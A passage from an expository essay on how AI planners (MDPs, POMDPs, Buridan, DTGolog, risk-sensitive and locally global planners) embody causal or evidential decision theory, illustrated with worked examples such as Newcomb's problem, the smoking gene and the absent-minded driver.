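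Pessimism would matter if part of the problem were unknown, and its effect would depend on which part. If the agent treated the contents of the closed box as unknown and independent of its policy, the worst case would be an empty box, and the maximin rule would lead it to take both boxes to guarantee $1. Suppose instead that the agent knew the contents depended on the forecast but knew only that the accuracy was between 0.5 and 1. Always taking one box would then guarantee an average of $5, and always taking both would guarantee $1. Choosing at random with equal chances would guarantee an average of $5.50, because the predictor would forecast one box half the time at any accuracy, so the same rule would lead the agent to toss a coin.

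Aryal and colleagues also measured how much an agent can lose by being cautious, using a gambling machine whose better arm might be a trap that occasionally loses 1,000. They compared the infra-Bayesian agent with an agent that averages over its beliefs, and measured regret, the shortfall from what the best policy would earn with full knowledge. When 99% of the worlds contained a trap but the averaging agent believed that only 1% did, its median regret was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 1% of the worlds contained a trap and the averaging agent's belief was correct, its median regret was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A strong planner accepts a similar loss when it takes route A in the delivery problem.

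## Planners that weigh probabilities

A strong planner rejects route B in the delivery problem because its description of the route includes the possibility that the parcel gets lost, but not how rarely that happens. Probabilistic planners store the probability of each outcome and use it to compute a weighted average over the outcomes. This brings them close to the expected-utility formula, usually in its causal version, although a modeller can make the same program evidential by specifying the probabilities differently.

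### Markov decision processes

Most of these planners work on a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. It has four parts:

- a set of states
- a set of acts
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that act a in state s leads to state s′
- rewards R(s, a), the number the agent collects for doing a in s

The state must contain everything about the past that helps predict the future. Poole (1998) calls this the Markov property in *Decision Theory, the Situation Calculus, and Conditional Plans*.

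A planner with a known model doesn't learn from experience. It takes the four parts as given and computes a policy with the highest expected total reward, usually by solving the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

V(s) is the best expected total from state s onwards, and the sum runs over the next states s′. In the version of the delivery problem where a failed trip on route B returns the parcel to the depot, the equation for the depot is V = max(10, 17 + 0.05 · V). Here 10 is the value of route A, and 17 is what one trip on route B earns on average. The planner can start from V = 0 and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. This gives 17, then 17.85, then 17.8925, and settles at about 17.89, with route B the better act at every step.

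In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the state. It receives observations instead, and the model gives the probability of each observation o in each state. An optimal agent can keep a belief state b, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and plan as if b were a state it could see. After each act and observation it updates b:

b′(s′) is proportional to P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

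Poole's example is an office robot looking for a key, which is in room 101 with probability 0.65. The robot's sensor detects a key in the same room 92% of the time and gives a false alarm 3% of the time. If the robot goes to room 101 and the sensor gives a positive reading, the probability that the key is there rises to about 0.98. If the reading is negative, the probability falls to about 0.13.

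### The act as an index

In an MDP, the act a in P(s′ | s, a) is an index that picks one distribution from a list. The notation looks like the conditional probability that evidential decision theory (EDT) uses. But an ordinary conditional probability comes from a joint distribution, which here would have to include a probability for the act, and an MDP doesn't specify one.

Poole compares this with two other ways to represent acts in a probabilistic network. In an influence diagram, an act is a node whose value the agent chooses, though someone modelling another agent could put a probability on it. In Pearl's causal models, an act is an intervention, written with the do-operator. Acts in Poole's system are "more like hypotheticals". The network covers every course of action at once and doesn't specify which one the agent takes.

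A POMDP planner can't treat its choice of an act a as evidence about a hidden state s. To do so, it would need Bayes' rule, P(s | a) = P(a | s) · P(s) / P(a), and a POMDP contains neither P(a | s) nor P(a). The planner instead weights each hidden state by its belief b(s), which is the same for every act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the same formula with P(s) in place of b(s), so the planner follows CDT by construction, even if its designers had no opinion about decision theory.

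If the hidden states in Newcomb's problem are "full" and "empty", the planner therefore takes both boxes. The predictor's record could change the probability of "full", but it would do so equally for both acts.

CDT and EDT recommend the same act when the agent observes the whole state, because the act then gives no further evidence about the state. Adding the missing factor P(a | s), which describes how the agent tends to act, gives the joint distribution P(s) · P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a). EDT conditions on both s and a, which cancels the first two factors and leaves P(s′ | s, a). CDT intervenes on a, which deletes P(a | s), and conditions on s, which cancels P(s), so the same factor remains.

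They also agree in a POMDP if the agent's acts depend only on what it remembers observing and doing, because the belief state already accounts for those memories. They disagree when some hidden fact influences the act by another path. Such a path exists if a predictor has read the agent's source code, or if a gene affects what the agent wants without the agent noticing.

### Buridan and the smoking gene

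Evidential reasoning can enter a planner when someone fills in the transition probabilities. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, found an example in Buridan, the planner by Kushmerick and colleagues that accepts a plan once its chance of success reaches a threshold.

Buridan's operators extend those of STRIPS. Each operator lists several possible consequences, each with a trigger, a probability and a set of effects. The trigger is a condition on the world when the agent acts, and exactly one trigger holds in any state. In Kushmerick and colleagues' main example, a robot tries to pick up a block. It succeeds with probability 0.95 if its gripper is dry and 0.5 if the gripper is wet. The gripper starts out dry with probability 0.7, so the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. If the user requires at least a 0.9 chance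 of success, Buridan adds a drying step that works 80% of the time. This raises the probability that the gripper is dry to 0.94 and the plan's chance of success to 0.923, so Buridan stops searching.

Buridan works forward in time from the initial probability of 0.7, which is the same whichever plan the robot is considering. This looks like causal decision theory, but Pollock shows that whether it is depends on the triggers.

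The test is a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In it, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but some people have a gene that makes them want to smoke and also gives them cancer. For illustration, suppose that everyone with the gene gets cancer and no one else does. The gene is present in 30% of people, in 60% of those who smoke and in 10% of those who don't. Smoking is worth +1 and cancer −10.

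A modeller can give the operators "smoke" and "abstain" one trigger each, which is always true. The probability of cancer is then 0.6 for "smoke", its frequency among smokers, and 0.1 for "abstain", its frequency among abstainers. Alternatively, each operator can have two triggers, "gene" and "no gene", with cancer certain if the gene is present and impossible if it is absent. The planner then takes the probability of the gene from the initial state, where it is 0.3 for both acts.

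| Triggers | Smoke | Abstain | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 1 − 10 × 0.6 = −5 | −10 × 0.1 = −1 | abstain |
| "Gene" and "no gene" | 1 − 10 × 0.3 = −2 | −10 × 0.3 = −3 | smoke |

The always-true trigger leads to EDT's recommendation, and the gene triggers lead to CDT's. Buridan itself has no utilities, but the results of its success test also depend on which triggers are used. For the goal "no cancer", smoking has a 0.4 chance of success and abstaining has a 0.9 chance with the always-true trigger, while both have a 0.7 chance with the gene triggers.

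A modeller can catch the mistake in the always-true version only if the state description includes the gene. Buridan then leaves the gene's probability at 0.3 after the agent smokes, so it calculates a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 that the agent has cancer but not the gene. That probability should be 0, because the gene is the only cause of cancer.

Pollock calls the quantity that planners should compute causal probability. For an act A and an outcome O, it has the same form as CDT's formula:

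C-PROB(O) = Σ P(B) · P(O | A and B)

where each background B is a complete combination of the earlier facts that bear on O. The backgrounds keep whatever probability they had before the act, because causal probability "propagates" only forward in time. The sum needs fewer terms than the definition suggests. Whether someone's parents had the gene is relevant to cancer, for instance, but adds nothing once we know whether the person has it.

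Buridan computes causal probabilities if every trigger settles the background, and ordinary conditional ones if no trigger does. If only some do, Pollock remarks, the result is a hybrid that probably means nothing. For example, suppose that a fraction q of people are over forty, and that age has no connection with smoking, the gene or cancer. A modeller uses the plain frequencies (0.6 and 0.1) for people over forty, and splits younger people by the gene. Smoking is then worth −2 − 3q and abstaining −3 + 2q. When half the people are over forty, the values are −3.5 and −2, which neither theory would give. The planner's advice also depends on the share of people over forty, though this is irrelevant to the choice. It recommends smoking if q is below one fifth and abstaining if q is above one fifth.

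Pollock suspects that Kushmerick and colleagues meant to compute ordinary conditional probabilities, in which case their semantics is wrong. It is also wrong for causal probabilities, unless they add a rule that triggers must specify the relevant background conditions. That rule would be demanding to follow, because a modeller would need to know about the gene to write the causal triggers for smoking and cancer, whereas anyone can count cancers among smokers. Programs that learn their transition model from records of behaviour can pick up the same correlations, and this problem becomes serious for sequence models.

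Causal probabilities are also easier to compute, which may explain why planners use them. A program can work them out one step at a time, forward from the initial state. If a later act could change the probability of an earlier fact, the program would have to revise what it had already computed. The Bellman equation works only if no such revision is needed.

### Expected utility inside a logic

Green's theorem prover could guarantee a plan but couldn't weigh risks. *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty* (Poole, 1997) combines logic with probability. Ordinary logic expresses uncertainty with "or", as in "the key is in room 101 or room 123". Independent choice logic instead puts all the uncertainty into independent choices, and a logic program works out what follows from them. Nature makes some of these choices and agents make the others. The logic assigns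 probabilities only to nature's choices, so here too the agent's act has none.

Poole's 1998 paper combines this logic with the situation calculus, the notation that Green used. A possible world w fixes the result of every one of nature's choices, including how acts that the agent never takes would have turned out. Its probability p(w) is the product of the probabilities of those choices. A conditional plan π, which may branch on sensor readings, leads to one final situation in each world and so has one utility there, u(w, π). The expected utility of the plan is

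EU(π) = Σ p(w) · u(w, π)

The plan appears in the utility but not in the probability. This is Savage's formula, and it gives the same answers as CDT if the act can't influence nature's choices.

In Poole's worked example, an office robot has to fetch the key and enter a locked laboratory. Its utility is 1,000 for entering the laboratory or −1,000 for falling down the stairs, plus whatever remains of a budget of 200. One plan sends the robot to room 101 by the direct route, which passes the stairs and carries a 10% risk of a fall. If the sensor responds there, the robot picks up the key and takes the long way round to the laboratory door. Otherwise it tries room 123. The worlds in which the door is locked, the key is in room 101 and everything works have a total probability of about 0.436, and the robot's utility in them is 1,090. The worlds in which it falls on the first trip have a total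 probability of 0.1 and a utility of −810. The plan's expected utility is found by multiplying each such group's utility by its probability and adding the results.

The answer to Newcomb's problem again depends on how the modeller sets it up. Poole recommends ordering statements by time, so that facts about the initial situation can't depend on later acts. If the modeller does this, "the box is full" is one of nature's choices, and the best plan is to take both boxes. But the modeller can also make "the forecast is right" a choice of nature, and then taking one box has the higher expected utility by Savage's formula.

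Poole and Pollock are both concerned with what counts as an act, since the planner has to know which distribution goes with each act. Pollock imagines an offer of $10 for wiggling the left index finger ten minutes from now, or $100 for wiggling the right one, which is paralysed and may not recover in time. Decision theory as usually stated compares the results of performing each act, so it recommends the right finger however unlikely a recovery is. Pollock instead evaluates trying to perform the act, and discounts the gain from trying by the probability that the agent will be able to try. Poole defines an act as a command that the controller sends to the motors. The robot can always send the command, and whether anything moves is part of the outcome.

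In *Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus*, Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues build decision-theoretic planning into a programming language, DTGolog. The programmer specifies the obvious parts of a robot's behaviour and leaves the other choices open. The interpreter then chooses the options with the highest expected value. DTGolog represents an uncertain act as several definite versions, one of which occurs, with probabilities that depend on the act and the situation.

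Boutilier and colleagues tested DTGolog on a robot that delivers mail in an office building. The program specified how to make each delivery, so the robot chose only the order of the recipients. When a high-priority recipient became less likely to be in, the robot served someone else first, without any change to the program. The interpreter needed about one second to plan for three people and six minutes for five, a problem with more than 2.7 billion states. When it had to choose every act itself, it could look only seven steps ahead, barely enough to serve one person. Fixing the delivery procedure saves computation, but a program that handles one recipient at a time rules out carrying mail to two neighbouring offices on the same trip.

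A footnote shows that DTGolog doesn't quite maximise expected utility. Its interpreter also tracks the probability that the program will run to completion. It ranks any option with some chance of completion above any option with none, whatever their values, and compares options that have some chance by expected value alone. This breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose options X and Y can be completed and are worth 0 and −10, while option Z can't be completed and is worth 100. The interpreter ranks X above Y and Y above Z. But it ranks every mixture of X and Z that gives X some chance above Y, so no mixture is exactly as good as Y.

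### Objectives other than expected reward

A planner can also keep the transition model and change what it maximises. The simplest alternative is to maximise the chance of success, which means choosing route A. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) treats this as an ordinary expected-cost problem by assigning a cost of −1 to the step into the goal and 0 to every other step.

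Ignoring cost is rarely sensible, so a common refinement is to find the policies with the highest chance of reaching the goal and then choose the one with the lowest cost. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) proposes this for problems in which failure is infinitely costly and every policy has some chance of failing. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank them.

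This rule also picks route A, and would still do so if A had a cost of a million and B failed once in a billion trips. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that the rule accepts any cost, however high, for an arbitrarily small gain in the chance of success. In the paper's example, a traveller wants to cross a river above a waterfall. There is a bridge 10,000 metres upstream, and the further the traveller walks before swimming, the smaller the risk. Under this rule, the traveller always walks to the bridge.

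No utility function can reproduce the rule, because it violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of continuity. The rule ranks a delivery that costs 2 above one that costs 10, and both above a lost parcel. But if the delivery that costs 2 carries even a tiny chance of losing the parcel, the rule ranks it below the certain delivery that costs 10. The rule satisfies the other three axioms.

Another option is to charge a finite penalty D for failure. Route A then costs 10 and route B costs 2 + 0.05 · D on average, so B is better as long as D is below 160. This is expected utility, but *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* points out that it can rank a state as worse than a dead end even though the goal is still within reach. Suppose D = 100 and a state's only act costs 10.1 and reaches the goal one time in ten. The state's expected cost is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, compared with 100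 for a dead end. Raising D doesn't prevent this if the cost of the act rises with it. The ranking is odd only to someone who wants success to come first. To an expected-utility maximiser, a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 is worth 10, which is less than the act's cost of 10.1.

Freire and Delgado's own proposal, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantic), adds a fixed bonus K for reaching the goal to a utility that falls with the total cost C:

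U = u(C) + K if the agent reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it doesn't

If u is bounded and K is larger than the distance between its bounds, every history that reaches the goal is better than every history that doesn't, whatever their costs. The planner can still accept a slightly higher risk of failure for a large reduction in cost, but K limits how much extra risk it will accept. For example, when u ranges from 0 to 1, any K above 89 guarantees that the planner prefers a 0.9 chance of success to a 0.89 chance, whatever the difference in cost.

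With u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the function from Freire and Delgado's experiments, route A in the delivery problem is worth 0.37 + K. Route B is worth 0.82 + 0.95 · K if a lost parcel costs only the 2 for the trip. The planner takes B when K is below about 9 and A when K is above that. GUBS is expected utility by definition, but the best act can depend on how much the agent has already spent, so the planner has to include the total cost so far in the state.

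### Planning with an attitude to risk

The same complication arises for almost any risk-sensitive planner. Koenig and Simmons's *Utility-Based Planning* (1993) gives an example with the utility function −√c, where c is the total cost. The agent chooses between a certain cost of 0.48 and an even chance of a cost of 0.10 or 1.00. The gamble has the higher expected utility if the agent has already incurred a cost of 0.10, but the certain cost does if it has already incurred 1.00. An agent that considers only its present state therefore can't choose correctly in both cases.

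Only linear and exponential utility functions avoid this, because they alone make the attitude to a gamble independent of past costs. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses the exponential form u(t) = (1 − e^(−βt)) / β. A positive β makes the agent averse to risk, a negative β makes it seek risk, and as β approaches zero the agent becomes neutral. The sure amount that is exactly as good as an uncertain total X, its certainty equivalent, is

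CE(X) = −(1/β) · log E[e^(−βX)]

where E is the average over the possible totals.

In the delivery problem, route A is worth a sure 10. The certainty equivalent of route B is 17 for a neutral agent, 15.2 at β = 0.1, 11.5 at β = 0.2 and 7.8 at β = 0.3. The machine switches to route A at about β = 0.237. The certainty equivalent approaches −2, the worst outcome, as β grows without limit, and 18, the best, as β falls without limit. *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, by Koenig, Muise and Sanner, describes these extremes as fearing the worst case and hoping for the best. Maximin and maximax are therefore limits of expected utility here, although neither is expected utility itself.

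Koenig and colleagues argue that AI research has concentrated too much on average cost, when many planning problems are one-time, high-stakes decisions, such as how to respond to an oil spill. Even exponential utility doesn't do everything they want, because it can't represent a deadline and it gives rich and poor agents the same attitude to risk, whereas people usually become less averse to risk as they grow richer.

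Much of the work from 2026 builds on exponential utility, which it calls "entropic risk". *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) applies it to tree search and describes it as the only risk measure that a planner can break down step by step. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) extend the tree search to objectives that depend on how often the agent visits each state, such as exploring a building evenly, which no sum of separate rewards can express. The planner still follows expected utility, with the utility assigned to the whole history.

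Some of the new objectives depart from expected utility. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) distinguishes a static objective, which applies the exponential formula once to the total reward, from a nested one, which applies it again at every step. The two coincide when there is no discounting and the number of steps is fixed. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) describes this case, where an act's value is the certainty equivalent of the sum of its reward and the next state's value.

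With discounting they differ. A common nested rule sets the value of a state to r + γ · CE(V′), where r is the reward now, V′ is the uncertain value of the next state and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose a payment with the same odds as route B (18 with probability 0.95, −2 otherwise) arrives after two steps, with γ = 0.5 and β = 0.2. If the agent learns the amount after the first step, the value is 3.8. If it learns the amount only when the payment arrives, the value is 2.9. The discounted totals and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so no utility function of the total can account for the difference. The agent would in effect give up some reward to learn the amount early, even though it can't use the information. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies a recursive objective of this type, partly because it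 allows a single fixed policy to be optimal from every state.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) departs from expected utility in another way. It scores each policy by its ordinary expected reward J, but picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^J. In the delivery problem, the odds are e^17 to e^10, or about 1,100 to 1, in favour of route B. If the user measured every reward in units ten times as large, the odds would drop to about 2 to 1, whereas an expected-utility maximiser's choice wouldn't change.

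Robust planners are designed for cases where the transition probabilities are uncertain. Koenig and colleagues describe designs in which an imaginary opponent picks the worst probabilities from a given range. If route B's chance of success lies between 0.5 and 0.99, its worst-case average is 8 and the planner takes route A. If the range is 0.9 to 0.99, the worst-case average is 16 and the planner takes route B.

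| Objective | Delivery problem | Expected utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | B | yes |
| Chance of success above a threshold (Buridan) | either route up to 0.95, only A beyond | no, breaks independence |
| Highest chance of success | A | yes, with two utility values |
| Success first, cost second | A, at any price | no, breaks continuity |
| Finite penalty D for failure | B if D is below 160 | yes |
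| GUBS with bonus K | B if K is below about 9 | yes |
| Exponential utility of the total | B if β is below about 0.237 | yes |
| Random choice weighted by e^J | B, about 1,100 times in 1,101 | no |
| Worst case over a range of probabilities | B if the range stays above 0.6 | only if the range is a single value |

None of these objectives makes a planner prefer taking only the closed box in Newcomb's problem if that box's contents are a hidden state, although the random chooser could still do so by chance.

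The objective matters more if the modeller writes the 90% accurate forecast into the transition probabilities. A risk-neutral planner then takes one box. A planner with exponential utility does the same until its risk aversion, β, reaches about 0.0022 per dollar, where each choice has a certainty equivalent of about $1,048. Above that value it takes both boxes, because its utility function gives more weight to avoiding the 10% chance of getting nothing than to winning the million.

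## Choosing whole plans instead of single acts

Probabilistic planners rank whole plans and policies by expected utility, although classical decision theory states that rule for single acts. Pollock argued that extending the rule to plans needs a defence, because ranking plans and ranking single acts can lead to opposite choices.

In Pollock's example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both loads fit on the truck at once, but the weight may damage the springs. If delivering either metal alone is worth 10, and delivering both in one trip is worth 16 after allowing for the springs, a rule that ranks these three acts picks the overloaded trip. But if there is time for two trips, the plan "gold first, then silver" is worth 20, so the best plan begins with an act the agent would reject if it compared acts one at a time.

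Acts can also interfere with each other. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock describes a delivery vehicle that has to decide where to recharge and whether to do it before or after dropping off a package. Recharging first may look best until the vehicle picks a cheap station far from the package's destination. Pollock concludes that agents should choose plans, and that an act is rational only as part of a rationally chosen plan.

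A defender of act-by-act choice can reply that "take the gold now" is worth 10 only if the agent then stops. If the agent will go back for the silver, the act is worth 20. The Bellman equation accounts for this by adding the value of the best continuation to each act. The truck example therefore counts against scoring acts in isolation, but not against scoring them together with what the agent will do next. Scoring them together requires the agent to predict its own later choices, which is harder when those choices are evidence about the world or when the agent loses its memory.

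### Acts an agent may be unable to try

Pollock's example of the paralysed finger gave a reason to score the attempt at an act instead of the act itself. But sometimes an agent can't even make an attempt. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn to ashes can't try to paint it red, because nothing they could do would count as trying.

Pollock therefore defines the expected utility of an act A as

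EU(A) = P(can try A) × [EV(try A | can try A) − EV(do nothing | can try A)]

where EV is the expected value of everything that follows. The difference in brackets is the gain from trying.

Suppose an agent gets $10 whatever it does. Act A would bring another $10, but the agent has only a 0.5 chance of being able to try it. Act B would bring another $1, and the agent can certainly try it. Either act succeeds if the agent tries it. Multiplying the total payoff by the chance of being able to try gives 0.5 × $20 = $10 for A and 1 × $11 = $11 for B. B scores higher, but this calculation leaves out the $10 that the agent keeps even if it can't try A. Pollock's formula gives 0.5 × ($20 − $10) = $5 for A and 1 × ($11 − $10) = $1 for B, so A scores higher.

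Pollock proves that this formula ranks acts in the same order as the ordinary expected values of the policies "try A if possible, otherwise do nothing" and "try B if possible, otherwise do nothing". In the example, the first policy is worth 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $10 = $15 and the second is worth $11. Using the repaired formula therefore still means maximising expected utility, but with the options described more carefully.

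The condition "can try A" also appears inside the brackets because being able to try A can be evidence about the agent's situation. Pollock imagines a war game in which the enemy may destroy an aircraft on the ground before the agent can use it. Suppose the probability that earlier raids have crippled the enemy's air force is 0.5, and that the aircraft survives with probability 0.9 if they have and 0.3 if they haven't. If the aircraft survives, the probability that the enemy is crippled rises to 0.75, so an attack is more likely to succeed. Because Pollock's theory is causal, it doesn't count the choice to attack as evidence about earlier events, but it does count being able to attack as evidence about them.

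The same formula applies to plans. Trying a simple sequence of steps means trying each step in turn until no further step is possible. Someone who puts water on for tea and then finds there are no tea bags has tried the plan, even though they didn't try every step.

Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, raises a more basic objection. A planner needs probabilities for statements of the form "if I did this act in this state, that outcome would result". The philosopher David Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, the probability of an "if" statement can't always equal the matching conditional probability, which here is the probability of the outcome given the act and the state. Shaffer finds no other satisfactory way to get the probabilities a planner needs, and concludes that decision theory is an inadequate model of human and machine planning.

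This conclusion seems too strong for planners that have a transition model. They use P(s′ | s, a) directly, and it doesn't have to be the probability that an "if" statement is true. Shaffer's objection matters more for the person who supplies that number, as in the smoking example, where the modeller's choice of triggers determined whether the planner followed CDT or EDT.

### Whether a best plan exists

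Pollock also rejects the idea that a planner should look for the plan with the highest expected value. Suppose an office robot has to deliver one copy of a document to either of two offices. Delivery is worth 5 at office 1 and 4 at office 2, so office 1 looks better. But if recharging the battery is worth 3, the plan "office 2, then recharge" is worth 7 and beats "office 1". The plan "office 1, then recharge" is worth 8 and beats both, until someone adds another errand to the office 2 plan. If a robot may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it may never adopt one.

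Excluding plans that combine unrelated errands would avoid this, but it would also exclude the two-trip plan for the gold and silver. Another option is to compare only universal plans, which cover the rest of the agent's existence and so can't be extended. Pollock replies that no real agent could construct one. An agent that distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings faces 2³⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10⁹⁰, more than Pollock's figure of 10⁷⁸ for the number of particles in the universe.

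Users of Markov decision processes can rightly reply that a problem with finitely many states, acts and steps has finitely many policies that don't use chance, so at least one of them has the highest expected utility. Pollock accepts this for "toy problems", in which the relevant states, acts and goals are fixed in advance. But the best policy for a small problem may not be part of the best policy for a larger one. In the delivery problem, a second parcel worth 9 on route A would raise that route's value from 10 to 19, above route B's 17.

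This shows that the best policy depends on where the modeller draws the boundary of the problem, not that no best policy exists. The comparison between the offices is also uneven because it adds an errand to only one plan. If the same errands are available after either delivery, and the robot evaluates each delivery together with its best continuation, office 1 is always the better choice. An agent with a finite lifetime and finitely many acts and observations has a best universal plan, even if no computer could find it. Without such limits there may be no best plan, for instance if a robot can always add one more worthwhile errand. For finite agents, Pollock's better argument is that searching for the best plan is too hard.

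A huge number of possible situations doesn't always make the search hard. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks. Each block has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. The agent can push a button up to 300 times. Each push costs $2, and each block removed earns $100. Each block has a 0.5 chance of being greasy. The arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. Between pushes, the agent can pay $1 to see which blocks remain. A planner that tracks beliefs about every block faces more than 10⁷⁴⁴ possible belief states.

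People quickly see that the best plan is to push each button once and never look. A first push is worth 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53 on average, so the whole plan is worth $15,900. A second push is worth only $8, because a block still on the table must be greasy. Pollock reports that none of the decision-theoretic planners in an earlier survey could solve the problem, and he takes this as a reason to build plans locally. But the example also shows that someone can establish that a plan is optimal without examining most of the situations that could arise.

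### Improving one overall plan

Pollock's replacement for the search for an optimum is "locally global planning". The agent keeps a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. Unlike a universal plan, it covers only the situations that those plans mention. The method is a loop:

1. Start with an empty master plan, M.
2. Construct a small plan for some goal and use it to propose a change, C, to the master plan. The change can add plans, remove them, or do both.
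3. Estimate the gain, EV(M after C) − EV(M).
4. Make the change if the gain is positive, and otherwise leave M as it is.
5. Go back to step 2. Whenever the agent has to act, it follows the current version of M.

The loop has no natural end, because further thought may always produce a better plan. Pollock expects the loop to work because the value of several plans combined is usually the sum of their separate values. When it isn't, for example because two plans rely on the same battery charge, the agent has to notice the conflict and repair one of the plans.

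Suppose the delivery machine considers route A first. It adopts A because doing so gains 10 compared with doing nothing. If it then considers route B, it can gain another 7 by replacing A with B. Adding B without removing A would lose 2, because the machine would make a second trip after the parcel had arrived. If the machine has to leave before it considers B, it takes A.

| Rule | Knows only route A | Then discovers route B |
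|---|---|---|
| Satisficing, at least 8 on average | takes A | keeps A |
| Satisficing, at least 12 on average | rejects A | takes B |
| Locally global planning | adopts A for now | replaces A with B |
| Expected-utility maximisation over both routes | not yet applicable | takes B |

A satisficer's standard can be so low that it stops early, or so high that it has nothing to act on. Pollock's planner instead requires only that a new master plan be better than the current one. It averages outcomes to get expected values just as an expected-utility maximiser does, but it compares master plans rather than single acts. Its choice can depend on which plans it finds first and how much time it has.

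In Newcomb's problem the planner takes both boxes, because Pollock computes expected values with causal probabilities.

A weakness is that the principle doesn't specify which changes to consider. If the truck's current plan is the overloaded trip, worth 16, then replacing it with a trip for either the gold alone or the silver alone loses 6. The planner reaches the plan worth 20 only if it considers replacing the overloaded trip with both separate trips in a single change. Pollock allows such changes, but calls the proposals for finding them tentative.

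### Evidence from later choices

When an agent plans several steps ahead, its later acts, like its next one, may be evidence about hidden facts. Everitt and colleagues extended CDT and EDT to cover this case.

In their model, an agent with history h performs an act a, receives an observation e with utility u(e), and repeats this until the end of its lifetime. Let π be its policy. All three of their theories use the formula

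V(h, a) = Σ P*(e) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations, and V(h, a, e) is the value of following π from then on. The theories differ only in the probability P*(e):

- Action-evidential theory uses P(e | h, a), which treats the next act as evidence.
- Policy-evidential theory uses P(e | h, a, π), which also treats following the rest of the policy as evidence.
- Causal theory uses P(e | h, do(a)), which treats the next act as an intervention.

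Each agent adopts a policy that it will still consider best at every later step, so it doesn't make plans it expects to abandon.

Causal theory has only one form. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities as intervening on each act, because intervening on later acts gives no evidence about hidden facts and can't affect earlier observations. In MacDermott and colleagues' model, a causal agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem when it chooses a policy, because its decision rule is a cause of the forecast. The proof doesn't apply to that model, since Everitt and colleagues place the hidden state before everything the agent does.

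To show how the evidential forms differ, they extend the problem of the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent is infected with probability 0.5. Being cured by a doctor has a utility of −4, and untreated infection has a utility of −10. If the agent doesn't see the doctor, it may meet a kitten before it learns whether it is infected. A healthy agent always meets one, while an infected agent meets one with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1. An infected agent pets it with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2, so both kinds of evidential agent would refuse to pet it.

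An action-evidential agent that stays away from the doctor assigns probability 0.4 to falling ill without meeting a kitten. If it meets a kitten and does not pet it, its probability of being infected falls to 1/21. Staying away is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3.

A policy-evidential agent already counts its future refusal as evidence. This lowers the probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten to 10/31, and staying away is worth about −3.5 to the agent. A causal agent would pet the kitten, and staying away is worth −4.4 to it.

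| Theory | Stay away | See the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | −4 | see the doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | −4 | stay away |
| Causal | −4.4 | −4 | see the doctor |

The policy-evidential result depends on a detail of the model. An agent that falls ill without meeting a kitten still has a second act, which has no consequences, and the model assigns a probability of one half to the act that the policy prescribes. If the agent had no second act in that case, staying away would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. An agent that conditions on a whole policy can therefore treat choices that have no effect as evidence.

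In another example, an agent facing Newcomb's problem can pay $300,000 before the forecast to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In this model, signing makes the predictor forecast one box. The causal agent values signing and then taking one box at $700,000, and refusing and taking both at $501,000 if it thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. It therefore signs, and the fine makes it later prefer one box. Both evidential agents refuse, because they would take one box anyway and, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, expect $990,000.

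### The absent-minded driver

Planning in advance and choosing on the spot can also seem to conflict when no predictor is involved. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must take the second exit from a highway to get home. Getting home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

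The driver therefore can't plan to do different things at the two exits, but can choose a probability p of driving on at any exit. The trip ends at the motel with probability p² and at home with probability p(1 − p), so the policy is worth

U(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

The best policy is to drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. Always driving on is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0.

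Now suppose the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under this policy, every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second, so 60% of all the exits the driver reaches are first exits. If the driver uses a new probability p from here on, its value seems to be

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × [p + 4(1 − p)].

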